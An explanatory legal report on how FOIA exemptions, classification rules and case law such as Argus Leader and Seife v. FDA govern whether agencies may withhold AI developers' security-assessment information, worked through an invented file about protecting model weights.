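# Legal protection for company security information shared with government

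## What do AI developers show government assessors, and why do they want it kept secret?

United States law offers several legal protections to companies that show the federal government how well they secure their systems. These protections limit how the government may release or use the information, or limit the company's liability for sharing it. The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone request a federal agency's records, but the agency can withhold records that fall under one of nine exemptions. The Protected Critical Infrastructure Information (PCII) program covers information about vital systems, such as the power grid, that companies voluntarily submit to the Department of Homeland Security. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (the 2015 Act) covers technical data about attacks and vulnerabilities.

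Congress passed these laws before today's AI models existed. They matter to AI developers now because federal agencies have begun testing the developers' models, and because the theft of a model could harm national security. A developer that expects its secrets to get out may refuse to cooperate. But if everything stays secret, outsiders cannot tell whether an assessment found a serious problem or whether anyone fixed it.

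### Model weights as a target

An AI model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers that training adjusts until the model performs well, so anyone who copies them has the model. The research organization RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at leading AI companies, for a study of how to protect weights. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, and Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million. A thief avoids that expense and needs only the model's architecture, which the thief might infer from the weights, and the computing power to run the model, which RAND then put at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). A developer can watch for abuse and close a customer's account, but it has no control over a stolen copy in somebody else's data center.

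A foreign state could profit from a stolen model like any other thief, but it could also use the model for hacking or weapons research with every safeguard removed. Chinese groups have targeted proprietary AI research and models, according to Google research cited in Infosecurity Magazine's *How AI Is Transforming China's Nation-State Hacking Operations*. TIME's *Exclusive Report*, from April 2025, described a study by Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the US government. Gladstone had learned of an attack on a major company's AI data center in which intruders stole intellectual property. Neither account shows that a state has taken a leading developer's model weights. RAND counted one known case, and arguably a second, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly.

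A state can copy some of a model's capabilities without stealing its weights. In distillation, a developer trains a new model on the answers of a better one. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) reports that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the FBI accused six Chinese companies of sending millions of requests to American models to do this. Distillation only yields an imitation, though, while stealing the weights gives the state the original model. Distillation also leaves traces that a provider can notice, such as accounts that run nonstop.

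### What an assessor sees and writes

An assessor is a government body, or its contractor, that examines a developer's models or security. Testing a model means finding out what it can do, such as whether it can break into computers. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests models by agreement with their developers. Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs agencies to build a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities. It also calls for a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to the most capable models for up to 30 days before their planned release to other trusted partners, on terms that cover confidentiality, intellectual property and nondisclosure. Developers can decline, because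 the order doesn't authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance.

Checking how well a developer guards its model weights requires more sensitive information. The usual measure is RAND's scale of five security levels, each matched to a more capable class of attacker. Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council official, said that better protection would require companies to isolate systems from outside networks, tighten control of suppliers and restrict what employees can access, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026). To judge these measures, an assessor has to see where the weights are stored and who can access them. In practice, this means reviewing network diagrams, logs of past intrusions, and the results of penetration tests, in which specialists try to break in and list what worked.

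The assessor may also learn research secrets during the assessment. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extended RAND's scale to the techniques behind AI progress, which can leak through a conversation or a glimpse of a screen. These techniques are very valuable. About every eight months between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power a language model needed to reach a given level of performance.

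Gladstone's study was private, but it gives an idea of what government assessments produce. Gladstone visited a data center with former special forces personnel who specialize in cyberespionage. An unredacted report circulated in the White House, and a redacted version was made public. Public readers learned that an attack costing as little as $20,000 could knock out a $2 billion data center for six months to a year, but the redactions removed the method.

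A public account of an assessment may be much less detailed than that. In December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security assessments had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3 on RAND's five-level security scale. The newspaper cited two people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not verify the report, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. Anthropic had already acknowledged in its August risk report that its measures could not stop government-backed hackers using advanced techniques, as Free Press Journal noted.

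### Who could use the information, and how

The most obvious reason to keep this information secret is that attackers could use it. With a network diagram, an intruder doesn't have to map the system from outside, and a list of unpatched flaws shows which weaknesses to exploit. FOIA adds to the risk because it opens records to "any person". Under the U.S. Code, only intelligence agencies must refuse requests from foreign governments and their representatives.

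Competitors would search the same file for clues to how the developer builds and runs its models. The Congressional Research Service's *Legislation to Facilitate Cybersecurity Information Sharing* listed fear of helping rivals among the economic reasons firms withhold information. The agency's *Cybersecurity and Information Sharing* (March 2015) explained that a trade secret keeps its legal status only while its owner makes efforts to keep it secret, and that voluntarily disclosing it to a third party generally weakens that status. A company therefore wants confidentiality terms in place before it shares anything.

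People who sue the developer would want proof of what it knew. To win a negligence case, a plaintiff must show that the defendant breached a duty of care and that the breach caused a real injury. Courts ask whether the company could have foreseen the attack, and a penetration test done beforehand is good evidence that it could. The Congressional Research Service nonetheless thought the added risk of such suits might be fairly minimal, partly because the company under attack usually bears most of the cost and partly because courts often refuse compensation for purely financial losses. The first reason may apply less to AI developers. If a thief used stolen weights to attack hospitals, the hospitals and their patients would suffer, though they would still have to trace the harm to the theft.

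Regulators might use a company's candid submission as grounds for an investigation. The standard example is LabMD, a medical laboratory in Georgia. In 2010 a cyber-intelligence company told the government that outsiders could reach billing information on nearly 9,000 LabMD patients through a file-sharing network, and the Federal Trade Commission used the information to open an investigation. The case is weak evidence that regulators punish candor, because LabMD had submitted nothing, but it does show that information given to one part of government can reach another that has enforcement powers.

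Investors could sell their shares, customers could cancel contracts, and either could join the lawsuits. Target's shareholders sued its directors and officers after hackers breached the retailer in 2013, alleging that they had taken inadequate precautions and misdescribed the damage. Securities and Exchange Commission guidance advises companies to disclose material cyber risks. A frank submission to an assessor could reveal that a company had known of such a risk and kept it from shareholders. The Congressional Research Service observed that some of what companies want to hide may be "simply embarrassing".

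### Four kinds of legal protection

Secrecy alone does not address all of these concerns. A record withheld from the public may still reach a regulator elsewhere in government, and a plaintiff can ask a court to order the company to produce its own copy. It therefore helps to separate the protections by what they prevent.

| Protection against | What the rule stops | What can still happen |
| --- | --- | --- |
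| Public release | The agency gives the record to a requester or publishes it | Other officials read it; a plaintiff seeks the company's own copy |
| Use in court | A plaintiff uses the submission as evidence in a civil suit | The plaintiff proves the same facts from other evidence |
| Use by regulators | An enforcement agency builds a case on the submission | The regulator opens a case on evidence of its own |
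| Liability for sharing | Someone sues over the act of sharing, for instance as a breach of privacy | Someone sues over the weak security that the submission describes |

One statute can combine several of these. *Federal Guidance on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2016) says the Act responded to fears of privacy and antitrust suits, release under FOIA, and loss of legal privilege (the right to keep certain communications, such as a lawyer's advice, out of court).

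None of the four legal protections stops someone who is willing to break the law. A foreign intelligence service that breaks into the agency's network can take the file whatever its legal status, which is presumably why Executive Order 14409 calls for cybersecurity and insider-risk terms as well as nondisclosure.

Rules against public release also differ in strength. Some permit an agency to withhold a record, and others forbid the agency to release it. Most FOIA exemptions, taken alone, only permit withholding, so an official who thinks the public should see an exempt record may still be free to release it unless another law forbids release. Under the U.S. Code, an agency may withhold an exempt record only if it reasonably foresees harm to an interest that the exemption protects, or if law prohibits disclosure. FOIA's third exemption covers records whose disclosure other statutes prohibit,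 including statutes that "leave no discretion on the issue". Under the statute behind the PCII program, for example, officials can face criminal penalties or lose their jobs for improper disclosure.

Permission to withhold information gives a developer less assurance than a prohibition on disclosure, because officials decide whether to release the information when a request comes in. A prohibition is also a greater obstacle for the public, since it binds even an agency that wants to issue a warning. FOIA gives agencies no authority to withhold information from Congress, however.

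### How a FOIA request proceeds

A requester first describes the records well enough for the agency to find them. The agency has 20 working days to decide whether it will comply, and it can usually add up to ten more in unusual circumstances, such as a request for a very large number of records. It has to make reasonable efforts to search its records, including those a contractor maintains for it. If an assessor looks at a diagram on the developer's screen and never takes a copy, the agency has no diagram to release, although it may have the assessor's notes.

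Officials next compare the records they found with the nine exemptions. Four matter most for security assessments: properly classified information, information that another statute protects, confidential business information, and certain internal government memoranda. An exemption rarely justifies withholding a whole document. The agency must release all segregable information, meaning whatever it can reasonably disclose after removing the exempt parts. It must also mark how much it deleted and under which exemption, unless the marking would do harm. In 1993 guidance, the Department of Justice reminded agencies to apply this duty to individual portions of a record.

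A requester who gets a refusal has at least 90 days to appeal to the head of the agency. If the appeal fails or the agency misses its deadlines, the requester can sue in federal district court. The judge considers the matter afresh and may read the records in private, and the agency must justify what it withheld.

That leaves the requester arguing about documents that only the other side has seen. According to LLRX's *FOIA Facts* (2003), FOIA plaintiffs originally got no description of what an agency had withheld. A federal appeals court changed that in 1973 in *Vaughn v. Rosen*. The agency must now list each withheld record or passage with the specific exemption that applies, in what is called a Vaughn index. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Vaughn index* entry suggests including each document's date, originator, subject and page count along with the justification for withholding it. Under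 the same entry, requesters have no right to an index before they sue.

Courts let agencies justify withholding records in different forms, but they require detail. In 2012 a judge accepted an index that gave the sender, recipients, date, time and subject of each document, according to a Department of Justice digest of rulings. In a 2020 case the Justice Department offered seven sworn statements instead of an index, and the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia found them inadequate because most did not describe the withheld records closely enough. A requester who is refused every page can therefore still learn that certain documents exist, when officials wrote them and roughly what they concern.

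### An invented file

The file described here is invented, and no real developer or agency stands behind it. Suppose that a developer of advanced AI, under no legal duty to do so, lets a federal agency examine how it protects its model weights. When the work ends, the agency has six things that someone might ask for:

- (a) the developer's network diagram, which shows where the weights sit and which machines can reach them;
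- (b) a penetration test that the developer commissioned and handed over, listing three flaws that nobody has patched;
- (c) the developer's log of an intrusion, with the internet addresses that the attacker used;
- (d) the agency's own report on the developer's security, which draws on the first three items;
- (e) the agency's one-line verdict that the weights are not safe from a state attacker;
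- (f) the fact that the assessment took place.

The case for secrecy is strongest for (a) and (b), though disclosing (b) becomes less dangerous once the developer fixes the flaws. The intruder already knows the addresses in (c), and other companies could use them to block the same intruder. The developer may mainly want to hide that anyone got in. The report in (d) contains both the developer's secrets and the government's judgment, so an agency would have to go through it passage by passage to separate them.

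The verdict in (e) might encourage an attacker to go after the weights, but it would not show them how to get them. It would interest investors and plaintiffs far more than attackers, and it is the part that citizens would most want to know. A developer might be glad to advertise that an assessment was completed (f), but much less glad to explain why the agency will not publish the result. If the agency lists its report in a Vaughn index, it has already disclosed that the assessment happened.

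## When can an agency withhold what a company submitted?

The network diagram, the penetration test and the intrusion log in the invented file all came from the developer. To withhold them, an agency will usually rely on FOIA's Exemption 4, which covers trade secrets and "commercial or financial information obtained from a person and privileged or ...". Congress didn't define "confidential", and the courts have redefined it three times.

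### Trade secrets and commercial information

Courts once treated almost any information that gave a company an edge as a trade secret. According to the *Department of Justice Guide to the Freedom of Information Act*, the federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit, narrowed the term in 1983 to secret and valuable plans, formulas, processes or devices that a company uses to make its product. Drug formulas and aircraft blueprints qualify under this definition. In 2001, the same court held that the features and performance of an airbag are not trade secrets because they describe the finished product rather than how it is made. The definition would probably cover a developer's training methods but probably not a diagram of how it guards the finished weights, so most security information has to qualify as confidential commercial information instead.

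The first requirement is that the information come from a "person", which means any individual or organization other than a federal agency. The exemption doesn't cover information the government generates, which is important for the assessor's own report. The person who submits the information need not be the one it concerns, so a consultant's findings about a developer could qualify whether the consultant or the developer gave them to the agency.

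The information must also be commercial. The D.C. Circuit reads that word broadly and asks whether the submitter has a commercial interest in the record. But in 2023 it added that the information must be commercial in itself, and that bad commercial consequences from its release are not enough. That casts some doubt on a 2015 ruling by a judge in Washington, who let the Department of Homeland Security withhold the names of companies in a security pilot program because publicity could affect them commercially or financially. That reasoning sounds much like what the appeals court later found insufficient.

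Judges have also disagreed about whether information on corporate compliance programs is commercial. These programs resemble security programs in that they govern how a company behaves rather than what it sells. The Justice Department's guide cites a 2018 decision that treated a description of one company's program as commercial. In 2021 a judge in New York refused to treat information about Volkswagen's program as commercial, because the agency had not shown that it was closely tied to information such as sales figures or inventories.

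The meaning of "commercial" was also at issue in a 2025 appeal, *Center for Investigative Reporting v. United States Department of Labor*, which Judge Johnstone (2025) wrote for the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states. Reporters had asked for several years of forms on which federal contractors report the race and ethnicity of their workforce. The court held that these figures are not commercial and ordered their release, according to the National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Affirms Disclosure of EEO-1 Reports Under FOIA* (2025). An assessor's file will also contain personnel information, such as how many employees can access the model weights, so after this decision a developer should not assume that everything it tells an assessor about its staff counts as commercial.

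Information that is "privileged" qualifies even if it is not confidential in the ordinary sense. In 1996 a federal court in Missouri protected analyses that a company had prepared at its lawyers' request, and held that giving them to an agency had not destroyed the privilege. A developer whose lawyers commission a penetration test to give legal advice could try the same argument.

### The competitive-harm test

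In FOIA's early years, judges mostly asked whether the submitter would normally have kept the information private, and some asked whether the government had promised to keep it private. The D.C. Circuit set a stricter test in *National Parks v. Morton* (1974). The plaintiff wanted audits and other financial records that the National Park Service required from companies running park concessions. The court held that such records were confidential only if their release was likely either to impair the government's ability to obtain necessary information in the future or to cause substantial harm to the submitter's competitive position. Because the companies had to provide the records, the court saw no danger that release would impair the government's ability to obtain such information. It sent the case back for findings on competitive harm.

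Under this test, a judge could order the release of a record that a company had closely guarded if the judge thought disclosure would do too little damage. Seven other appeals courts had adopted the test by 1992, when the D.C. Circuit reconsidered it.

### Voluntary submissions in Critical Mass

The case that prompted the reconsideration resembles a voluntary security assessment more closely than any other classic Exemption 4 case does. After the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, the operators of America's nuclear power plants formed the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. The institute collected candid comments from plant employees about what had gone wrong, wrote reports, and gave them to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission on condition that the agency not pass them on. In 1984 a group called Critical Mass Energy Project requested the reports under FOIA.

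The early rulings favored the group. In 1987, a panel of the D.C. Circuit pointed out that the commission could compel its licensees to produce the reports, so it would still get the information if the institute stopped volunteering it. In 1991, another panel asked for testimony from working-level employees on whether confidentiality affected their willingness to talk. The full court then voted seven to four to throw out both opinions.

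Judge Buckley (1992), in *Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, kept the competitive-harm test for information that a company has to provide. For voluntary submissions he substituted a much easier test, under which information is confidential if the submitter would not customarily release that kind of information to the public. He reasoned that an agency that compels information mainly needs to know that it is reliable, while an agency that relies on volunteers needs them to keep volunteering, and people "whose confidences have been betrayed" will probably refuse. Buckley called this "a matter of common sense". The new test made the employees' testimony that the 1991 panel had asked for unnecessary, so the court adopted it without that evidence on whether protecting confidences makes companies cooperate.

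Critical Mass Energy Project warned that agencies and industry could now hide information by agreeing to call its submission voluntary. It alleged that the commission had been planning much broader mandatory reporting until the institute offered its voluntary system instead. The court did not find that this had happened, but it said FOIA does not require an agency to use its powers in the way that makes the most information public. The warning is relevant to AI developers because Executive Order 14409 also relies on voluntary cooperation. When the court ruled, information submitted under a mandatory scheme would have faced the stricter test.

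Ruth Bader Ginsburg, then a judge on the D.C. Circuit, objected in dissent that a company could make a whole category of information confidential just by withholding it long enough to establish a custom, with no judge asking whether the custom was reasonable. The majority answered that the agency still had to prove the custom. That is a real burden, but it doesn't answer her objection, because proof that a company customarily withholds information doesn't show that it has a good reason to.

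### Argus Leader

The Supreme Court did away with the competitive-harm test in 2019. The case began when the *Argus Leader*, a South Dakota newspaper, asked the Department of Agriculture how much each store in the country took in food stamps from 2005 to 2010. The department released the stores' names and addresses but not their sales. The department's witnesses testified at trial that retailers use estimates of their rivals' sales to decide where to build, and that real figures would make those estimates much better. The judge accepted that release could do some competitive harm but could not say that the harm would be substantial, so she ordered the department to release the figures.

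The department chose not to appeal. The Food Marketing Institute, a trade association for grocers, took over the case and won six to three in the Supreme Court. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), Justice Gorsuch found that dictionaries from the 1960s defined "confidential" as "private" or "secret" and didn't mention competitive harm. The 1974 court had taken the competitive-harm requirement largely from testimony about a different bill, which Congress never passed. Gorsuch also saw no good reason for the word to have different meanings for voluntary and compelled submissions.

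Gorsuch drew two possible conditions from dictionary definitions. The owner must keep the information private, and perhaps the recipient must also give some assurance of keeping it secret. He held that the first is always necessary. He did not decide whether the second is, because the department had long promised retailers that it would protect their figures, so the figures met both conditions. The holding is therefore limited to information that its owner "customarily and actually" treats as private and gives to the government under an assurance of privacy.

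Justice Breyer dissented in part, joined by Justices Ginsburg and Sotomayor, as SCOTUSblog's *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* records. The dissenters agreed that the harm need not be substantial or competitive, but they wanted agencies to show some harm. Gorsuch dismissed this as a policy argument about the benefits of disclosure. By then Congress had already added a harm requirement to another part of FOIA, but it did not apply to the newspaper's request, which predated it.

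The newspaper also argued that the grocers had nothing to gain from winning, because Exemption 4 would only allow the department to withhold the figures, and it could still release them. The Court answered that the government had said unequivocally that it would not. This matters to developers because the exemption by itself didn't guarantee that the figures would stay confidential, though a criminal statute called the Trade Secrets Act may prohibit officials from releasing such information.

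### The test that agencies now apply

The open question about assurances left agencies without a complete rule. The Justice Department's *Step-by-Step Guide for Determining if Commercial or Financial Information*, which the department last updated in 2022, deals with this by asking three questions in order:

1. Does the submitter customarily keep the information private or closely held? If not, the information is not confidential and the inquiry stops. The practice of the whole industry can sometimes supply the answer.
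2. Did the government give an express or implied assurance of confidentiality when it received the information? If it did, the information is confidential.
3. If it gave no assurance, did it indicate that it would make the information public? If it did not, the information is confidential. If it did, the submitter could not reasonably have expected secrecy, and the information is not confidential unless other factors outweigh this.

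The company therefore benefits when the agency has said nothing about confidentiality. An agency can give an express assurance in a letter, a regulation or a notice on its website, according to the Justice Department's *Exemption 4 after the Supreme Court's Ruling*. A long history of protecting similar records can amount to an implied assurance. The confidentiality terms that Executive Order 14409 calls for would presumably count as express assurances if the agency and the developer put them in writing before the developer shares any information.

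Courts differ on how much an agency's assurance of confidentiality matters. The Justice Department's guide reports that judges in Washington, D.C., treat a missing assurance as one factor among several, while some judges elsewhere have assumed that an assurance is necessary. In 2021 a California judge went further, holding that a loan application's references to FOIA and the Privacy Act were enough to warn borrowers of possible disclosure. A developer might want to check whether the standard clauses in its agreement with an assessor contain similar references.

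Whichever version a court uses, the first condition has to be proved with facts. Judges look at whether the company limits access to the records internally, marks them as confidential and makes outsiders sign nondisclosure agreements. They also expect sworn evidence. In another 2021 case, a judge in Washington rejected the Fish and Wildlife Service's declarations because nearly all the company objections behind them were unsworn, and the rest was too vague. Marking a file as confidential will not help much if the developer can't explain under oath who was allowed to open it.

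### The company's chance to object

Agency officials often don't know how a company treats its records, or what a rival could learn from them. Executive Order 12600, which President Reagan signed in 1987, therefore requires an agency to notify a company when it may have to release confidential commercial information the company submitted, and to allow a reasonable time for objections. If the agency decides to release the information anyway, it must first tell the company why. The company can then file a lawsuit, known as a reverse-FOIA suit, to stop the release.

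Agencies used to ask companies mainly about competitive harm. Since 2019 the Justice Department has told agencies to ask instead about the two conditions in *Argus Leader*, which are how the company treats the information and what the government promised. If thousands of companies are involved, an agency might not write to each one. In the workforce case, the Labor Department published a notice in the Federal Register in 2022 and gave contractors a chance to object, according to Proskauer's *Ninth Circuit Orders Release of Federal Contractor EEO-1 Reports*. Only a handful of companies build the most advanced AI models, so a developer can expect the agency to contact it directly.

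A company can end up helping to redact the records it submitted. When the journalist Charles Seife sought Sarepta Therapeutics' clinical reports, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sent them to the company in July 2017, and the agency and the company spent August adding and removing redactions. Sarepta later joined the lawsuit and supplied the main evidence for keeping the redactions. It was a reasonable source because it knew its market far better than the agency did, but it also had the most to lose from disclosure.

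### What harm counts

An agency usually can't withhold a confidential record unless it also foresees harm from releasing it. Congress added this requirement in 2016, for requests filed after June 30 of that year, because it thought agencies were using exemptions to withhold records whose release would hurt nobody. In 2022 Attorney General Merrick Garland told agencies to address the requirement in their final response letters, as the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Foreseeable Harm Standard* notes.

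In 2019, two district courts disagreed about what interest Exemption 4 protects. A judge in northern California held that it protects confidentiality itself. On this view, the requirement to show foreseeable harm adds nothing, because releasing a confidential record always destroys its confidentiality. A judge in Washington, D.C., held that the agency must show that disclosure would genuinely harm the submitter's economic or business interests and thereby discourage others from submitting similar information.

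In *Seife v. FDA*, Judge Chin (2022) of the Second Circuit in New York gave the first answer from an appeals court. Sarepta had won accelerated approval for a drug against a fatal muscle disease after two small studies of the same twelve patients. FDA reviewers had unanimously recommended against approval, but a senior official overruled them. Seife, who had written about the agency's practices, received more than 45,000 pages with parts of the study reports blacked out.

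Chin rejected the California reading because it would make the 2016 requirement meaningless. He reasoned that the exemption covers only commercial or financial information that comes from a person, so the harm must be to that person's commercial or financial interests. He also rejected Seife's proposal to measure harm by the loss in the information's economic value, because he found no basis for that proposal in the statute.

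Seife still lost. A Sarepta executive had explained in detail how rivals could use the redacted material to design their own studies or predict the company's next moves. Seife's own expert conceded that some of it had a "small incremental value to competitors", which disputed only how much harm there would be. Seife's public health arguments also failed because FOIA has no exception for them. Chin called the dispute inside the FDA concerning but found that it did not affect the outcome.

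The company therefore has to suffer some identifiable commercial harm, which is close to what Breyer wanted in 2019, but a small amount seems to be enough. Agencies fail mainly by being vague about the harm. In a passage quoted in *Vanda Pharmaceuticals Inc. v. Food and Drug Administration*, the D.C. Circuit required agencies to identify the harm and link it to the specific information they withhold. The Justice Department's guide describes a 2022 case in which a judge found it reasonable for an agency to fear that companies would become less candid, but ruled that its evidence of harm was too vague for it to win at that stage.

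### The diagram, the penetration test and the log

The network diagram (a) should be the easiest of the three to withhold. Developers keep such diagrams to a small group of employees, and an assessor would normally promise confidentiality. The best precedent is a 2021 ruling that found foreseeable harm in releasing a report that described, among other things, the technology a bank used to detect financial crime, because competitors could exploit it and other companies might stop cooperating. A developer can also argue that the diagram would help a thief steal its main product, the weights.

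That last argument works because the theft would cost the developer money. Under Chin's reading, the harm that stolen weights could do to a hospital or national security does not count under Exemption 4. An agency worried about those dangers would need another exemption, such as the one for classified information.

The agency also has a good case for withholding the penetration test (b), at least while the three flaws remain unfixed. It would need to explain under oath why the findings are commercial, or it could have the same problem the government had over Volkswagen's compliance program. It could explain that the flaws lie in systems the developer uses to build and sell its models.

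If the developer fixes the flaws while a lawsuit is pending, the requester may not benefit, because Chin held that courts judge an agency's decision as of the time it was made. The requester may therefore do better to file a new request than to continue the suit. To refuse again, the agency would have to name some other harm, perhaps that the test reveals how the developer's defenses work in general.

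The outcome is much less certain for the intrusion log (c). In 1998 a judge in Illinois held that records of medical emergencies on airline flights were not commercial, because the emergencies were chance events that merely happened during a commercial operation. A requester could say the same of a break-in. The agency would respond that the D.C. Circuit accepted the nuclear institute's reports as commercial, even though they also described things that had gone wrong. The utilities' fortunes in that case depended on how safely they ran their plants, and a developer's may similarly depend on how well it guards its models.

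Harm is also harder to show for the log, since the attacker's internet addresses are of very little use to a rival. Embarrassment alone will probably not help the developer, because a court in Washington held in 2013 that damage to a company's reputation does not make information commercial. The developer has a better argument if it can show that customers would leave, but after the D.C. Circuit's 2023 decision the log itself would still have to be commercial. A sensible agency might release the addresses and dates but black out the names of internal machines and the account of how the intruder moved between them.

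Sharing the log with a few other companies would not by itself end its protection. The Supreme Court required information to be private "or at least closely held". The Justice Department's guidance relies on an earlier ruling that a person can speak in confidence even when they know a limited number of others will hear.

### When the developer has already published some of it

A company cannot claim that a fact is private when it has put the same fact on its website. In 2021 a judge in Washington rejected a confidentiality claim for a street address on this ground. If the developer has published a simplified version of its network diagram, the agency should release whatever the public version shows.

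If part of a diagram is already public, the rest can stay secret. In 2022 a judge in California held that a patent with general information about a technology did not make a detailed user guide to that technology public. Similarly, a developer's blog post saying that it keeps its model weights on isolated machines would not entitle anyone to learn which machines those are.

Seife's case shows that a requester has to identify precisely what is already public. He argued that "substantially similar" information about Sarepta's drug was already public, so releasing the rest could do no harm. Chin rejected the argument because Seife had not specified which data was public when he filed his request. The district court had helped him more by ordering Sarepta to check its redactions again for publicly available information, and some pages came back with redactions removed. A requester who wants the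 developer's diagram should therefore find the published version, note its date, and ask the agency to compare the two line by line.

Publication can also make future records harder to withhold, because the first condition depends on what a company customarily does. A developer that published a full log after every intrusion would have a hard time claiming that the next log was confidential.

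## Can an agency withhold its own findings about a company?

The last three items in the invented file came from the agency: its report on the developer's security (d), its one-line verdict (e) and the fact that it carried out an assessment (f). Exemption 4 is hard to apply to them because it covers only information "obtained from a person" outside the federal government. To withhold its own conclusions, an agency has to show either that releasing them would reveal what the company told it or that another exemption applies.

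### Findings that give away the submission

Courts look at where the information came from. In 2023 a federal judge in New York said the key question is who originally supplied it, not necessarily who wrote the document, according to the Department of Justice's summary of *Smolen v. FAA*. The department accordingly tells agencies in its training slides (2023) that a company's information keeps its status when officials rework it in an inspection, summary or audit.

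In the leading early case, decided in 1979, the D.C. Circuit let an agency black out parts of its own audit report because readers could have used the figures to work out a contractor's data. In 2000, another appeals court extended this reasoning to a ratio that the Labor Department had calculated from numbers employers gave it.

The D.C. Circuit returned to the question after two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded the plane, then cleared it to fly again in November 2020. A passengers' group asked for the documents behind that decision, including four that contained the FAA's own comments on Boeing's work. The group argued that Exemption 4 should protect an agency's writing only where it repeats or summarizes what a company said, not where it analyzes what the company said. Judge Tatel (2023), in *Flyers Rights Education Fund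 v. Federal Aviation Administration*, rejected that distinction because it is not in the statute. He asked whether releasing the comments would reveal Boeing's confidential information and accepted the FAA's sworn explanation that it would.

Tatel's test also limits what agencies can withhold. He wrote that an agency can sometimes disclose its analysis without revealing the underlying information, in which case the exemption doesn't apply. Even when its comments contain exempt information, the agency will often be able to release part of them. The FAA had released two of the four documents with redactions and withheld the other two completely, which Tatel took as a sign that it understood the difference. Under this test, an assessor's sentence about which office machines can reach the weights is as protected as the diagram it came from, while a sentence saying that the developer's network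 controls are too weak for its most valuable model reveals much less.

Courts have reached different results on whether findings from the government's own tests or inspections count as information obtained from the company. In 1969 a court ordered the Veterans Administration to treat its hearing aid test data as its own information. Manufacturers had supplied the hearing aids, but government staff had produced the data with their own expertise and equipment. In 2004 the Ninth Circuit held that inspectors' notes on the weight, color and sugar content of a company's raisins were obtained from the company. The Justice Department's guide cites both decisions. They are hard to reconcile, because a hearing aid's performance is as much a property of the product as a raisin's sugar content is.

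An agency that tests how well a model can hack is in much the same position as the Veterans Administration. An assessor who records which doors in a data center are unlocked is more like the raisin inspectors. The Ninth Circuit's raisin decision applies in California, where several leading developers have their headquarters. But FOIA also lets a requester sue in Washington, D.C., or where the requester lives, so a requester can usually avoid that decision.

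### The government's own acts

The best precedent for a requester is the Second Circuit's *Bloomberg, L.P. v. Board of Governors of the Federal Reserve System* (2010). In spring 2008, during the financial crisis, the news organization Bloomberg asked the Federal Reserve Board which banks had taken emergency loans, how much they had borrowed, when, and against what collateral. The Board replied that the banks had in effect supplied this information, because each loan matched the bank's request.

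The court disagreed. Bloomberg had asked for records of the loans, not the applications, and no loan existed until a Federal Reserve Bank approved it. The Board's economist had described how officials reviewed requests and checked collateral before approval. The court admitted that readers could infer things about a borrower from its loan, such as that it had asked for the money, but held that this did not turn the government's information into the bank's. It distinguished the 1979 audit and the employers' ratio as company data that an agency had "slightly reprocessed", whereas Bloomberg wanted a record of the government's "own executive actions".

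The Board also argued that publicity would deter troubled banks from borrowing, which would defeat the purpose of the loans. An agency that relies on AI developers to volunteer information would make much the same argument. Two other appeals courts had accepted similar arguments, before the Supreme Court redefined "confidential" in 2019. The Second Circuit found the Board's argument plausible but told it to take the matter to Congress, since a rule that let agencies withhold whatever they thought harmful would leave little of FOIA. A group of banks asked the Supreme Court to take the case, and the Department of Justice opposed the request in its *Brief for the Federal Respondent in Opposition* (2010).

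### Classification

Exemption 1 covers properly classified information, whoever wrote it. President Obama (2009), in *Executive Order 13526*, set the rules for classifying. All four of these conditions must hold:

- an official with classification authority makes the decision;
- the government owns or controls the information, or someone produced it by or for the government;
- the information falls into one of eight categories;
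- the official can identify or describe the damage to national security that disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause.

The authority to classify information for the first time belongs to the President, the Vice President, agency heads and others whom the President designates, and officials who hold a written delegation from them. A contractor hired to assess a developer doesn't have this authority. If its staff think a finding needs classifying, they must protect it and send it to an agency with the right authority, which has 30 days to decide.

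The category that best fits a security report covers "vulnerabilities or capabilities" of systems, installations and infrastructure "relating to the national security". A private company's computers do not automatically qualify, so the agency would have to explain how they relate to national security. The simplest explanation would be that a foreign state could use stolen weights against the United States.

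The government produced (d) and (e), so they easily meet the ownership condition. Whether the developer's network diagram meets it is less clear. The agency's copy is arguably under government control, but the order does not define "control". The developer still owns the original, so classifying the copy would not obviously stop the developer from publishing the diagram.

Findings about what a model can do may be classified from the start, under the testing process that Executive Order 14409 calls for. The order lets agencies share those results with developers. It doesn't require a similar process for judging how well developers guard their weights, so a report like (d) would need a separate classification decision.

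Officials may not classify information to hide a violation of law, inefficiency or an administrative error, or to spare any "person, organization, or agency" embarrassment. They therefore can't classify an unfavorable report just because it would embarrass the developer. But a report that embarrasses a developer by describing its weak defenses would usually help an attacker too, and an official can truthfully give that as the reason for classifying it. The ban is more useful when a report shows that the agency itself was slow or careless. It also matters once the developer has fixed every flaw and embarrassment is the only harm left.

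Obama's order also bars officials from classifying information when they have significant doubt about the need to, but this rule creates no right a court can enforce. Officials must mark which portions of a document are classified. When only a small amount of the material is classified, they should put it in a separate addendum where practicable, so that the rest can circulate. But they may classify a collection of unclassified facts if the facts together reveal something sensitive that none of them reveals alone. They may also classify a record after somebody has requested it under FOIA, but they must consider each document separately, and the agency's head, deputy head or designated senior official must take part personally or direct the work.

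### Drafts and advice

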